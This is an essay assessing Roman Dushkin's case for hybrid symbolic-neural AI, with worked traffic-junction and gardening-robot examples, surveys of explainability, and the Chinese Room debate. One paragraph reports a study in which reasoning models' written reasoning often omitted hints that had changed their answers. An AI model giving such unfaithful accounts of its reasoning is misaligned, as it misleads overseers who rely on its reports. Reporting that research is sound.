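# Roman Dushkin's case for combining symbolic and neural AI

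## Who Roman Dushkin is and what he means by hybrid AI

Roman Dushkin is a Russian artificial intelligence (AI) developer who also runs a company and lectures at a university. Since the late 2010s he has argued that engineers should build AI systems by combining neural networks, which learn from data, with programs that reason with explicit, written knowledge. He calls this the hybrid paradigm. The international research field with the same aim is usually called neurosymbolic AI.

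Dushkin has taught at MEPhI, Moscow's nuclear research university, since 2023. His staff page, MEPhI's *Dushkin R.V*, lists him as a senior lecturer in the Department of Cybernetics and credits him with long experience of AI for transport and smart cities. He also wrote a 2019 textbook on AI. By September 2026 he was general director of A-Ya Expert, according to *Expert Links Fear of AI to "Magical Thinking"* (2026), a report by the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva. The report also calls him a professor at an international institute for management research. His 2021 papers list a different firm, the Artificial Intelligence Agency, as his affiliation. No record shows that the two firms are the same company, so a product of one is not evidence about the other.

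### The two approaches at a junction

Traffic lights that favour late buses illustrate the symbolic approach (the numbers here are invented). An engineer writes rules for the controller, such as "if a bus is within 100 metres of the junction, the bus is late, and the pedestrian crossing is empty, hold the green light for ten more seconds." The controller also stores current facts, for example that bus 14 is 80 metres away and three minutes late, and that nobody is on the crossing. The rules and facts together make up its knowledge base. A program called an inference engine compares the facts with the rule's conditions, finds that all three hold, and extends the green. If a driver in the cross street complains, the engineer can print the inference trace, which records the rule and the three facts behind the decision. If the city finds ten seconds too long, the engineer can change that number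 in the rule.

The rule has to be given the fact that a bus is coming, but a camera delivers only a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. Writing rules that identify a bus from such a grid, in rain, at dusk and for every model of bus, is hopeless in practice, so engineers use a neural network, which is a long calculation in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes the results on. During training, the engineers feed in thousands of images that people have labelled "bus" or "no bus", and a correction procedure repeatedly shifts the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error. The trained network turns a new image into a score, say 0.97 for "bus". What it has learned about buses is spread across many weights, none of which need stand for a wheel or a windscreen. This makes it hard to tell why an image scored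 0.97, which is why such a network is called a "black box".

A hybrid controller combines the two. The score of 0.97 passes a threshold, so the controller records that a bus is present and applies the rule. But if the network mistakes a delivery lorry for a bus, the lorry may get the green light.

### Dushkin's definition

Dushkin calls the symbolic side of AI "top-down" and the neural side "bottom-up". *Semantic Supervised Training for General Artificial Cognitive Agents* (2021), which he wrote with Vladimir Stepankov of MEPhI, sorts all AI research into these two paradigms. The top-down paradigm covers methods for acquiring, representing and computing with knowledge. Dushkin and Stepankov write that its main feature is the ability to make decisions and explain the reasons for them, and that its drawback is that knowledge-based systems are hard to teach. The bottom-up paradigm trains a system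 on data, which is an effective way to solve a specific problem but produces a black box.

The hybrid paradigm combines symbolic and neural AI in one system. In the version the two authors sketch, the two are separate components. Neural networks handle perception and language, and a symbolic inference engine chooses the response.

In principle, the two parts of a hybrid make up for each other's weaknesses, because the symbolic part explains and the neural part learns. Whether real hybrids explain themselves any better is an empirical question. But this argument does not show that a hybrid would have understanding, which is what Dushkin and Stepankov most want. They write that a bee recognises flowers that hold nectar without understanding what it is doing or why, and they think pattern recognition by machine lacks understanding in the same way. They concede that top-down methods have not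 produced understanding either, even though those methods work with knowledge and meaning from the start. Combining two parts that lack understanding does not obviously produce a whole that has it, so the hybrid needs something more. Dushkin and Stepankov propose a large web of associations between concepts, which the artificial agent extends by asking a teacher questions.

Others also use Dushkin's terms. *Evolving Cognitive Architectures* (2026) divides cognitive architectures, which are general blueprints for an artificial mind, into the same top-down, bottom-up and hybrid kinds. It lists LIDA, CLARION, SOAR and ACT-R as the best-known hybrids, some of which are decades old.

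*Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* (2023) raises a more awkward point for Dushkin. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, proposed the original hypothesis that manipulating symbols is both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. The 2023 paper argues that neural networks are themselves hybrid symbol systems, not just the numerical half of a coarse combination. If that is right, Dushkin draws the line between the paradigms in the wrong place, because one of his two components is already a hybrid. An engineer might still want a separate rule base, even if the network already has symbols, because people can read and edit the rules.

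### McCarthy, Minsky, and the neats and scruffies

Dushkin and Stepankov also give an incorrect history of the division. They trace it to two of the first AI researchers, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, at the Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They write that McCarthy advocated the top-down methods, or "pure" AI, and Minsky the bottom-up methods, or "dirty" AI. One error is the laboratory's name, which MIT first used for a laboratory formed in 2003, some four decades after McCarthy had left for Stanford.

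"Pure" and "dirty" look like "neat" and "scruffy" translated into Russian and back. Roger Schank, who worked on programs that process ordinary language, introduced the original labels in the 1970s. He wanted to distinguish his work, which represented everyday knowledge in large, loosely organised networks of concepts, from that of McCarthy and others who built on formal logic. Neats look for a single formal theory and want to prove that programs based on it are correct, while scruffies use any mixture of methods that makes a program behave as intended, which they check by testing. McCarthy was clearly a neat, and the usual account puts Minsky's group at MIT among the scruffies, so Dushkin and Stepankov classify both men correctly under this distinction.

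But the distinction between neat and scruffy AI differs from the one between symbolic and neural AI. Schank's networks of concepts were symbolic, and so was SHRDLU, a much-cited example of scruffy work at MIT. In SHRDLU, Terry Winograd's hand-written procedures moved blocks about a simulated table in response to typed English, without a neural network or training data. Neural networks can be called neat or scruffy, depending on whether one looks at the mathematics of optimisation behind them or at the trial and error that goes into making one work.

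Minsky is a poor choice to represent the neural side. With Seymour Papert he published *Perceptrons* in 1969, a book best known for proving what simple neural networks cannot compute. *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (Minsky, 1990) addresses the dispute directly. ("Connectionist" is an older word for the neural approach.) Minsky uses "top-down" and "bottom-up" much as Dushkin does, except that his bottom-up builder may start from small programs or elementary logical principles as well as from models of brain cells. He criticises both sides, arguing that symbolic systems reason and search well but cope badly with exceptions and with problems where many weak clues interact, as in pattern recognition. Neural networks, he argues, recognise patterns well but are bad at parsing, causal analysis and planning towards a goal. He considers which approach is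 best to pursue "simply a wrong question" and calls for integrated systems that exploit the advantages of both.

That is the hybrid paradigm in outline, about three decades before Dushkin and Stepankov's paper. Minsky's theory of meaning is also similar to theirs. He held that a thing's meaning lies in how it connects to other things we know, and they explain understanding as the activation of associated pieces of knowledge.

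Minsky and Dushkin differ on how to join the pieces. Minsky wanted several representations of the same situation to run in parallel, with a management scheme that switches to another when one fails. The sentence "Mary gave Jack the book" should call up a picture of the scene, a script for the act of giving, and default assumptions about Mary, Jack and the book, all at once. In the hybrid that Dushkin and Stepankov describe, each stage has its own method and passes its result to the next. At the bus junction, a controller built on Minsky's plan would have a second way to find the bus when the camera image was poor, perhaps from the timetable. A strict sequence of stages has no such fallback unless the engineer adds one.

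The mistake about Minsky does not affect Dushkin's definitions, which do not depend on who first held which view. But it makes combining symbolic and neural AI look like a newer idea than it is. Readers who trust the 2021 account will think the two founding camps are still unreconciled, when the supposed leader of one had argued in print for reconciling them.

### Older hybrids and the reply to Marcus

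Engineers were also building hybrids by then. According to Loginom's *Hybrid Intelligent Systems*, an entry in a software vendor's wiki and not a strong source, the term "hybrid intelligent systems" was established in the 1990s. It first meant a combination of neural networks and expert systems (programs that apply a specialist's rules), and later also covered fuzzy logic and genetic algorithms, according to the same entry. Larry Medsker published a book called *Hybrid Intelligent Systems* in 1995, and A. V. Kolesnikov published a 711-page Russian book under the same main title in 2001.

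Dushkin lists both books as references in *Why the Future is with Hybrid AI Systems*, his reply to the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Marcus had posted *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* in January 2018, when neural networks with many layers were attracting most of the attention and money in AI. He described ten limits of the technique, including its need for large amounts of data, its opacity and its weakness at open-ended inference, and recommended combining it with symbol manipulation. In his abstract, Dushkin calls the tone of Marcus's paper pessimistic, notes its warning about another round of hype, and promises a view of the direction AI development should take, which his title gives as hybrid systems.

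Marcus had therefore largely reached this conclusion before Dushkin did. He had been trying to reconcile neural networks with symbols since at least 2001, when he published *The Algebraic Mind*, which Dushkin also cites.

The website that hosts the abstract of Dushkin's article gives no date for it. The article responds to a paper from January 2018, and the newest work it cites is a Russian deep learning textbook from 2018, so it was most likely written that year and no earlier. The journal is probably *Ekonomicheskie strategii* (Economic Strategies). Aleksandr Ageev, a contributor to that journal and co-author of Ageev, Kutin and Khokhlova (2025), has an e-mail address at the website that hosts the abstract, and he directs the institute where Dushkin holds the title of professor.

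The reference list also includes Dushkin's own earlier work, a 1999 paper with G. V. Rybina and a 2011 book. Both are about extracting and processing knowledge with "NE-factors", a Russian term for the ways in which knowledge can be incomplete, imprecise or uncertain. By the time he joined the argument over deep learning, he had worked for nearly twenty years on this kind of knowledge, which is what rule-based systems handle worst. Other entries deal with fuzzy sets and the mathematics of combining uncertain evidence, so by "hybrid" he may well have meant more than a neural network plus a set of rules.

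Dushkin and M. G. Andronov published *The Hybrid Design for Artificial Intelligence Systems* in 2020. That year Dushkin also used a hybrid model to argue against the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese Room", a thought experiment about a person who follows rules for answering questions in Chinese without understanding the language. His 2021 paper with Stepankov draws on both papers.

### The other Russian "hybrid"

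In Russian work, "hybrid intelligence" can also mean a combination of human and machine. Ryjov (2022), in *Problems of hybrid intelligence systems development*, uses the term for human-computer systems that help organisations with planning. These systems help work out what to change, for instance how to get the greatest effect from a fixed budget or a given effect for the least money, whereas ordinary analytics describes the past or forecasts the future. Efimov and Lapteva, in *The Pedagogy of Hybrid Intelligence*, expect a future workforce of teams that combine people, AI models and AI agents, and want universities to prepare students for it.

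The two meanings are easy to confuse because the same complaints lead to both. Krinkin and colleagues (2021), in *Co-evolutionary hybrid intelligence*, object that AI built on data needs enormous computing power, that nobody can collect the data for some complex objects, and that the solutions come without explanations. Dushkin makes the last objection in nearly the same terms, but he would add a knowledge base, while Krinkin and colleagues would bring in people and have human and machine intelligence develop together. A sequel, *Co-evolutionary hybrid intelligence is a key concept for the world intellectualization* (2022), rejects the idea of AI as one more independent tool and expects the merger to help with problems as large as pandemics and controlling the climate.

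Other Russian authors hold views closer to Dushkin's. The philosopher Vinnik (2022), in *On the Possibility of a Hybrid Artificial Mind*, argues that the brain itself is a hybrid of algorithmic procedures and learning mechanisms, and that trying to create an artificial person by purely neural means is a mistake. Goncharov, Nechesov and Sviridenko (2024), in *Hybrid Artificial Intelligence*, combine large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, with methods from logic and probability. Shilov, Ponomarev and Smirnov, in *An Analysis of Methods of Ontology-Oriented Neuro-Symbolic Intelligence for Collaborative Decision Support*, use the international term for the combination, "neuro-symbolic".

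So the meaning of "hybrid" in a Russian title depends on what the author is combining. At the bus junction, Ryjov's hybrid would be a dispatcher working with planning software, and without the dispatcher it would no longer be a hybrid. Dushkin's would combine a camera, a neural network and rules, and would keep running without a dispatcher. His design does give a person a role, as a teacher who answers the agent's questions, but the teacher is outside the system.

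## Does a hybrid system explain itself better and fail less?

People who favour hybrid AI usually expect that users will be able to find out why the system acted and that it will make fewer mistakes. Dushkin's published work contains most of an argument for the first claim but almost none for the second.

The argument about explanation has four steps:

1. Neural networks learn well from data, but they are black boxes.
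2. Symbolic systems can give reasons for their decisions, but they are hard to teach.
3. In a system that joins the two, each part supplies what the other lacks.
4. So the joint system can both learn and explain itself.

Dushkin and Stepankov state steps 1 and 2 outright, with the qualification that networks learn well when the problem is specific. Step 3 is implicit in how they want an agent to learn, with machine learning identifying what is in front of the agent and symbolic methods then connecting it with concepts the agent already has. They do not draw the conclusion in step 4. They discuss explanation only when they compare the two approaches, and they hope to gain understanding by combining them. Step 4 is therefore a reconstruction, though it is hard to reject for anyone who accepts the other three.

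They write very little about reliability. They do not claim that a hybrid errs less often than a network on its own, and they report no test. Their closest remark is that understanding the situation is "the key to competent decision making". If anything, they favor networks on accuracy, because networks already beat people at some recognition tasks, and they see no fundamental obstacle to further improvement. The abstract of *Why the Future is with Hybrid AI Systems* does not mention reliability.

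Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, call neurosymbolic methods the most promising path to AI that combines pattern recognition with robust reasoning, particularly where people need explanations and systems they can trust. One reason to look beyond neural networks, according to an article in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, is that deep learning lacks the performance guarantees customary in the field.

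### An ambulance at the junction

In an illustrative case at the same bus junction, with invented numbers, a camera image scores 0.96 for "ambulance", so the controller records that an ambulance is approaching. One of its rules is to turn the light green for an approaching ambulance if the pedestrian crossing is empty. The crossing is empty, so the light turns green.

But the vehicle is a baker's van, white with an orange stripe. An engineer who prints the inference trace will find the rule, the two facts that triggered it and perhaps the score. The trace accurately records what the inference engine did, but it doesn't explain why a baker's van scored 0.96. Perhaps most of the ambulances in the training photographs were outside hospitals, and there is a hospital behind this junction. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar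 error, in which a network trained to tell dogs from wolves mistakes a dog for a wolf because there is snow in the picture.

So Dushkin concludes that the whole system explains itself when only part of it does. The trace covers the step from "ambulance" to green light, but the mistake happened before that step.

How much this matters depends on who needs the explanation. Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of a semi-autonomous car that fails to slow for a cyclist. To take over, the driver needs to know only that the car has not recognised the cyclist, whereas someone diagnosing a crash needs a detailed record of the car's decision process. At the junction, a motorist who sat at a red light may be satisfied to hear that the controller had recorded an ambulance, but that will not satisfy the engineer who has to stop it happening again.

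The symbolic side has problems too, because Step 2 assumes that people can follow the reasons a symbolic system gives, and with enough rules they cannot. Beaudouin and colleagues recount that researchers were already working on explanation in the 1970s, when systems of hand-written rules were in fashion, and that those rules grew too complex for users to understand easily. A system can also hold more axioms than anyone could read. Cyc, a store of common-sense knowledge that the computer scientist Doug Lenat began in 1984, now holds more than 25 million, according to *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a Scientific American article by Nicola Jones that first ran in Nature in November 2025.

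A trace helps because it lists only the rules that contributed to one decision. Beaudouin and colleagues call this a local explanation, as opposed to a global one, which covers how the whole system works. An engineer can learn from a trace why the light turned green at 8.15 on Monday and still not know what the controller would do if two ambulances arrived at once.

How hard symbolic systems are to teach is also a matter of degree. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, points to Meta-DENDRAL, a Stanford program of the 1960s and 1970s. It learned rules from examples for interpreting mass spectra, the measurements chemists use to work out a molecule's structure. A system can evidently learn and give readable reasons without a neural network, at least when its data are clean measurements. Data from a road junction are rarely that clean, which is the real reason to use a network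 there.

### How recognition errors add up

Suppose that the decision to turn the light green depends on three recognitions: that the vehicle is an ambulance, that its blue lights are flashing, and that the crossing is empty. Suppose also that each is right 95% of the time and that the errors are independent. Then all three are right with probability

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86,

or about 86% of the time, however sound the rules are. With ten recognitions the figure drops to about 60%. To get three recognitions back up to a joint 95%, the engineers would have to raise each of them to about 98.3%.

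The assumption that errors in the three recognitions are independent is probably false, since fog impairs all three at once. This matters little here, because however the errors are related, the chance that all three recognitions are right is between 85% and 95%, which is never higher than the chance that a single one is right.

The best reply is that a wrong recognition need not become a wrong action. Rules can reject implausible inputs, such as an ambulance travelling at 400 kilometres an hour, or one that appears in the middle of the junction for a single frame. They can also require two sensors to agree. Suppose the controller has a camera and a microphone that detects sirens, and each misses 5% of ambulances and gives a false alarm for 5% of other vehicles. If both must agree and their errors are independent, false alarms fall from 5% to 0.25%, but missed ambulances rise from 5% to nearly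 10%. The city can therefore choose which kind of error it would rather have, though it can't eliminate error, and anyone can dispute the choice because the rule is written down.

This kind of check catches only what is impossible or inconsistent. In 2023, Lenat and Gary Marcus described how GPT-3, an early language model, translated a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date into Cyc's logical language. Scientific American reports that the result looked right, but one statement had the date touching the object. A rule that only physical things can touch each other would catch that error, but no rule of that kind would catch the model writing "red" instead of "blue".

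Rules can also forbid actions outright. Traffic signals have long had a conflict monitor, which cuts in if two crossing streams of traffic both get a green light. Mättas, Järv and Tammet, in *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence*, describe the equivalent for learning systems, a "shield" that blocks disallowed actions while the system is running. The hybrid can therefore offer a real guarantee, but how much it covers depends on where the system gets its facts. The controller knows which lamps are lit, so it can enforce a ban on conflicting greens whatever the network does, but it can enforce a ban on green while a child is on the crossing only if the network has recognised the child.

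When something goes wrong, the engineers can find which part caused the error. If the trace contains a false fact, they retrain the network or raise the threshold; if the facts are true but the action was foolish, they edit the rule. They could not locate an error this way in a single network that turned camera images directly into lamp colours. This advantage is more modest than self-explanation, but it may be more useful to the people who maintain the system.

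Jiayuan Mao, who trained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a system with the division of labour that Dushkin favours, in which a network recognises objects and a symbolic program answers questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. Mao told Jones that a pure network needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy on this task and that the hybrid needs a tenth of that. With 1% of the examples, the hybrid reaches 92%. At 99% accuracy the two systems fail equally often, so the hybrid's advantage here is that it needs less training data. Another of Mao's hybrids comes closer to showing that hybrids fail less. It did far better than a system based on neural networks at guiding a robot that met unfamiliar objects while washing dishes or making tea.

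### How much of a hybrid people can read

The ambulance example is only one design, and a poor design might make hybrids in general look worse than they are. Zhang and Sheng (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, looked at 191 studies and asked whether a person can read the representation that passes between each system's network and its symbolic part, and whether a person can follow how the system reaches its decision.

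| Explainability | What a person can read | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Neither the link nor the decision process, on the whole | 74 |
| Medium-low | Parts of both | 110 |
| Medium | All of one or the other | 3 |
| Medium-high | All of both, with a translation step between network and logic | 1 |
| High | The whole decision process, with network and logic sharing one representation | 3 |

The two lowest classes hold 184 of the 191 studies, or 96%. One system in the bottom class works much like the ambulance controller. A network extracts concepts such as colour and shape from an image, and explicit rules then derive the answer. Zhang and Sheng still rate it low because nobody can inspect how the network arrived at the concepts. The only system rated medium-high plays text-based games, so its input is already in words. The three highest-rated systems all use logical neural networks, in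 which each artificial neuron corresponds to an element of a logical formula.

Zhang and Sheng conclude that loosely coupling a neural network with a symbolic component does not make the network easier to explain. The hybrid that Dushkin and Stepankov sketch looks loosely coupled, since its neural and symbolic components are separate.

Zhang and Sheng based these grades on their own judgement from reading papers, and the grades do not measure whether an explanation helped anyone. The grading is also strict, since one opaque stage lowers the grade of a system whose other stages are easy to follow. Zhang and Sheng think that neurosymbolic systems are somewhat more transparent than conventional AI, but not transparent enough for critical uses. The survey therefore counts against the claim that a hybrid fully explains its decisions, but it does not show that hybrids are as opaque as plain neural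 networks.

Mättas and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to mid-2026, treat understandability and reliability as separate goals that each need their own evidence. They coded 152 papers by whether a benefit was measured, supported by a formal result of limited scope, only claimed, or not evaluated at all. The recurring drawbacks they list include the limited scope of guarantees and the risk that the symbolic artefact is itself invalid. The false fact about the ambulance is an example of the second drawback.

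Language models now write out their reasoning in ordinary words, and a symbolic part would have little to add if those accounts were accurate. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested the accuracy of such accounts in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers, and looked at the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

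An inference trace cannot leave out a decisive rule in this way, because the engine records each rule as it applies it. This is the hybrid's strongest advantage in explanation. The trace omits whatever happened inside the network, but it accurately describes the steps it covers, which a model's fluent account of itself may not do.

### Did AI slow down without symbols?

In 2021, Dushkin also called it indisputable that research on weak AI, meaning systems for particular tasks, was starting to slow down because such systems could not solve general problems. If he was right, developers would need a new approach, such as the hybrid one he was proposing.

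The record since then is against him. In November 2024, when the research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, the leading models solved under 2% of it. The next month OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported about 25% for its model o3, and scores have kept rising. Even in 2021, Dushkin and Stepankov wrote that the achievements of GPT-3 "amaze the imagination", which did not fit a slowdown.

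The models behind these gains are no longer narrow, but they are still neural networks that learn from data. Their breadth therefore doesn't support Dushkin's argument, because he relied on the slowdown to show that more of the same approach would not be enough.

Symbols may still have played a part in recent progress. Current models write and run programs, and Scientific American counts programming languages such as Python as symbolic. Mättas and colleagues are stricter, counting a system as neurosymbolic only if symbolic operations constrain, check or otherwise take part in its training or inference. Merely calling an outside tool does not qualify. How much of the progress belongs to hybrids therefore depends a good deal on the definition.

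Jones reports that in a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the vast majority of members said neural networks alone would not be enough to match or surpass human intelligence. Most thought the systems would also need a substantial amount of symbolic AI. The survey measured members' opinions and did not test what networks can do.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way networks learn. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for 2024, argues that since the 1950s researchers have kept building human knowledge into their programs and losing to methods that rely on more data and computing power. Sutton told Jones that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". Jones reports the usual counterexample, the chess program Stockfish, which pairs a neural network with a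 symbolic tree of allowable moves. But that tree encodes the rules of chess, which are exact and complete and don't have to be learned from data. Dushkin wants an agent to build up a web of everyday concepts with a teacher's help, which is much closer to what Sutton is criticizing.

Symbolic methods may suit science better than everyday life. King argues that machines able to do research must combine neural learning with logic, probability, causal reasoning and formal records of what they did. He and his colleagues built one such machine, a robot called Adam, to study yeast genes. It represented rival hypotheses in logical form, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and revised the probability of each. King grants that the most visible successes of AI in science are neural predictors such as AlphaFold 2, which often work without explicit theories. But people give a predictor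 its question, training data and measure of success, and he thinks a scientist, human or machine, has to do more than answer a question. King's argument is about how to design such machines, and he has experience of building them, but AlphaFold 2 shows that a system can achieve a lot without following his design.

Mathematics offers firmer evidence. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Its neural network searches for proofs written in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. A small program checks every step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the whole proof if one step fails. This check works the same way however opaque the network is. Mathematicians may never learn why the model tried a particular lemma, but they can read the lemma and see what follows from it.

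This hybrid gives both a readable justification and a guarantee, and it is the best recent support for combining symbolic and neural AI. In Dushkin's design, however, the symbolic engine chooses what to do, while here the network does the creative reasoning and the symbolic part only checks it. The guarantee is also limited, because Lean cannot tell whether the formal statement of a theorem expresses what the mathematician meant. A person has to check this, but only once for each theorem. A junction controller has to turn images into facts all day, with nobody there to correct it if it mistakes a baker's van for an ambulance.

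## How Dushkin's hybrid agent is meant to learn and decide

Dushkin developed his design for a hybrid agent over several papers. The first was *The Hybrid Design for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a 2020 conference paper with Andronov. According to its abstract, it gives a general scheme for a hybrid system and explains what each subsystem does. In *Hybrid Bionic Cognitive Architecture for Artificial General Intelligence Agents*, Dushkin and Stepankov (2021) took on the broader goal of AI that can handle any cognitive task a human can, and added bionics, the practice of borrowing designs from living things. In *Hierarchical Associative Memory Model for Artificial General-Purpose Cognitive Agents*, Stepankov and Dushkin (2021) proposed a memory loosely modelled on columns of cells in the human cortex. This memory would let an agent use its own "life experience" to interpret a situation.

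Their paper on semantic supervised training, also from 2021, gives the fullest account because it follows a signal from sensor to action.

### From sensor to action

Suppose that someone builds a gardening robot to this design, and that it comes across a slug on a sorrel plant. (The robot is an illustration. The component names are those of Dushkin and Stepankov.)

1. **Sensors** deliver camera frames, sound and the pressure on the robot's gripper, after some filtering.
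2. The **Center of Integration of Sensory Signals** merges these into one description: a soft, brown, silent thing on a stem.
3. The **Associative-Hierarchical Memory** "excites" the concepts connected with that description, such as "plant" and "animal". It works with two data banks, one of general information about the world and one of the agent's own experience, and continually updates both.
4. The **Decision-Making Center** takes the excited concepts, lists possible reactions and picks the best. The robot might remove the thing, leave it alone or ask the gardener about it.
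5. The **Linguistic Processor** puts the decision into a form that other agents can understand, and the **actuators**, here a loudspeaker and a gripper, carry it out.

Dushkin and Stepankov deliberately don't tie any of these parts to a particular technology, but they give one example of how to build them under the hybrid approach. Neural networks at each end would serve as the Center of Integration and the Linguistic Processor. The symbolic core between them would use a semantic map (a store of concepts arranged by their relations) as the memory and an inference engine as the Decision-Making Center.

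The Linguistic Processor handles only what the agent says. When the gardener answers "it's a slug", the sound comes in through the microphone like any other signal, and the scheme specifies no component for turning the sentence into a fact. This is a serious gap, because the agent learns by asking questions.

### The child and the slug

Dushkin and Stepankov describe a two-stage method they call semantic supervised learning. In the first stage, the agent learns from labelled examples, as in ordinary supervised learning. In the second, it compares what it has recognised with its knowledge base, links the new concept to old ones where it can, and asks a teacher about the missing links. A complete agent would also find patterns in unlabelled data and learn strategies by trial and error, but Dushkin and Stepankov leave those methods aside.

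Their example is a preschool boy on summer holiday at his grandmother's, who notices a slimy brown lump on a sorrel stem.

| What happens | What the boy gains |
|---|---|
| He asks what the lump is, and his grandmother says it is a slug | A word attached to some images |
| He finds more of them and asks if they are slugs too; she says yes | More images for the same word |
| The images and the word replay in his head, perhaps during sleep | A lasting ability to recognise slugs |
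| He asks what a slug is and hears that it is a snail | An "is a" link that puts "slug" under "snail" among living things |
| He asks whether it bites and hears that he can touch it | A fact about how to treat slugs |
| He watches the slug | Attributes such as colour and softness, and links to "creature" and "lives on sorrel" |

Naming and replay produce only a recogniser. The network of concepts starts to grow when the boy hears that a slug is a snail, because this connects the new concept to something he already knows. The conversation is also supposed to teach him how to decline the Russian word, but that part of the example is muddled. The adult says a slug is "not who, but what", which suggests an inanimate noun, but the authors conclude that the noun is animate.

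The adult's other answer is a bigger problem. Slugs are related to snails, but people usually use "snail" to mean the kind with a shell. If the robot classifies slugs as snails and its memory holds that snails have shells, an inference engine will conclude that slugs have shells, even though the camera images show none. Dushkin and Stepankov do not explain how the agent should resolve a conflict between its teacher and its own observations, so a grandmother's loose remark could become a premise for the robot's later inferences about slugs.

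The boy also has to notice that he doesn't know whether slugs bite. Dushkin and Stepankov say that procedures for finding such gaps in knowledge are an important feature of their approach. They assign these procedures to the Decision-Making Center but don't describe any.

Dushkin, Lelekova and colleagues (2022), in *Structure of associative heterarchical memory*, supply some of the missing detail. ("Heterarchical" replaces "hierarchical" because a heterarchy has no single order of rank.) They define the memory as a set of five parts:

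AG = ⟨S, C, P, H, L⟩

S is the set of abstract symbols, C is general knowledge, P is particular knowledge, H is the agent's personal history, and L is the set of associative links between items in the other four. A symbol consists of an identifier and a set R of sensory samples, sorted by sense. For the robot's slug this would be

slug = ⟨identifier, R⟩, with R = R(sight) ∪ R(hearing) ∪ R(touch).

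The identifier is an arbitrary string, so whatever connects the symbol to real slugs has to come from R.

The agent's memory stores facts as "hyperlinks", connections that can join more than two items. Each hyperlink follows a template whose roles come from a list of nine, including subject, object, location, time, cause and purpose. "Grandmother showed the boy a slug in the garden" fills the subject, object and location roles of "show". One fact can also fill a role in another, so the memory can hold "the boy recognised the slug because his grandmother had shown him one".

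The agent could also use templates like these to find gaps, although Dushkin and colleagues don't propose it. For example, the time of the showing is empty, so the agent could ask about it. But they point out that some roles will stay empty, and an agent that asked about every one would soon tire its teacher. The boy stops asking for names once he is satisfied, but the formal description includes nothing that corresponds to being satisfied.

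### Understanding as activation

Dushkin and Stepankov's agent is supposed to move from recognition to understanding when it focuses on a set of stimuli and all the relevant pieces of knowledge become active through their links. For example, a robot that outputs "slug" has recognised something, and it begins to understand it if "slug" also activates "safe to touch" and "lives on sorrel".

The definition depends on how the robot determines which concepts are "relevant". In the 2022 description, every link has a weight between 0 and 1 and every item has a level of excitation, but Dushkin and colleagues leave the procedures that use these numbers to later articles. Suppose each concept has links to 20 others and every link passes activation on. Three steps out from "slug", up to 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 concepts are active, probably including many that have nothing to do with slugs. To prevent this,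 an engineer might multiply the weights along each path and ignore anything below 0.5. But two links of 0.7 give 0.49, so the robot would never get from "slug" to a concept two such links away, and it would retrieve very little. Until someone specifies a rule that avoids both problems, the definition describes what the memory is supposed to do more than how to build it.

### Searle's room and Harnad's dictionary

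Even with a good rule, activation may not amount to understanding. In Searle's 1980 Chinese Room thought experiment, a man locked in a room satisfies the Chinese speakers outside by looking up the shapes in their questions and copying out the ones his rule book prescribes. Sepetyi explains in *Can the Chinese robot think?* that this is meant to show that executing a program is not enough for thinking that involves understanding.

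Dushkin (2020), in *On J. Searle's "Chinese Room" from the Hybrid Model*, answers Searle with an abstract architecture and claims that any agent built that way, natural or artificial, can understand in the sense he defines. Searle can easily reply that the agent fits Dushkin's definition but that the definition doesn't capture understanding.

The sensors don't settle the matter either. Searle had considered a robot version of the room and thought it changed nothing. If a camera on the roof feeds numbers into the room, the man inside has more symbols to shuffle but still doesn't know that they come from a slug. He could also run Dushkin's memory by hand, with a pencil and a ledger of links. A defender can say that the man is only one part of the machine, which understands as a whole. Sepetyi discusses Vadim Vasilyev's related objection that a room with devices for gathering outside data becomes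 a "Chinese robot" to which we may attribute a mind that understands. Whether such replies work depends on whether the right organisation is enough for understanding. Dushkin's argument requires that it is, which a diagram of the organisation can't establish.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Stevan Harnad turned the worry into an engineering question: how can symbols mean something to the system itself, and not just to the people who read them? He compared the system to someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every definition leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. This is a serious objection to explaining understanding by links, because adding entries to the dictionary wouldn't help the learner. Dushkin and Stepankov suggest that the agent take its general knowledge from ready-made stores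 such as Cyc, but on Harnad's view that would only add more entries.

The two of them address this in a paper on the grounding problem, which MEPhI lists under 2023, and Dushkin and colleagues summarise the approach in their 2022 article. The agent attaches each abstract symbol to what its various senses have recognised, so that a word for a physical thing, such as "slug", leads to images and a feel of slime as well as to other words.

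It is also close to Harnad's own proposal, which was already a hybrid. He wanted to ground elementary symbols in categories learned from the senses, suggested neural networks for the learning, and thought the remaining symbols could be built from the grounded ones. For example, a child who knows horses and stripes can grasp "zebra" from a description. In 2005 the philosophers Taddeo and Floridi reviewed eight attempts at grounding, including Harnad's, and concluded that none worked. By their test, a solution fails if it builds meaning into the agent or takes it from someone who already has it.

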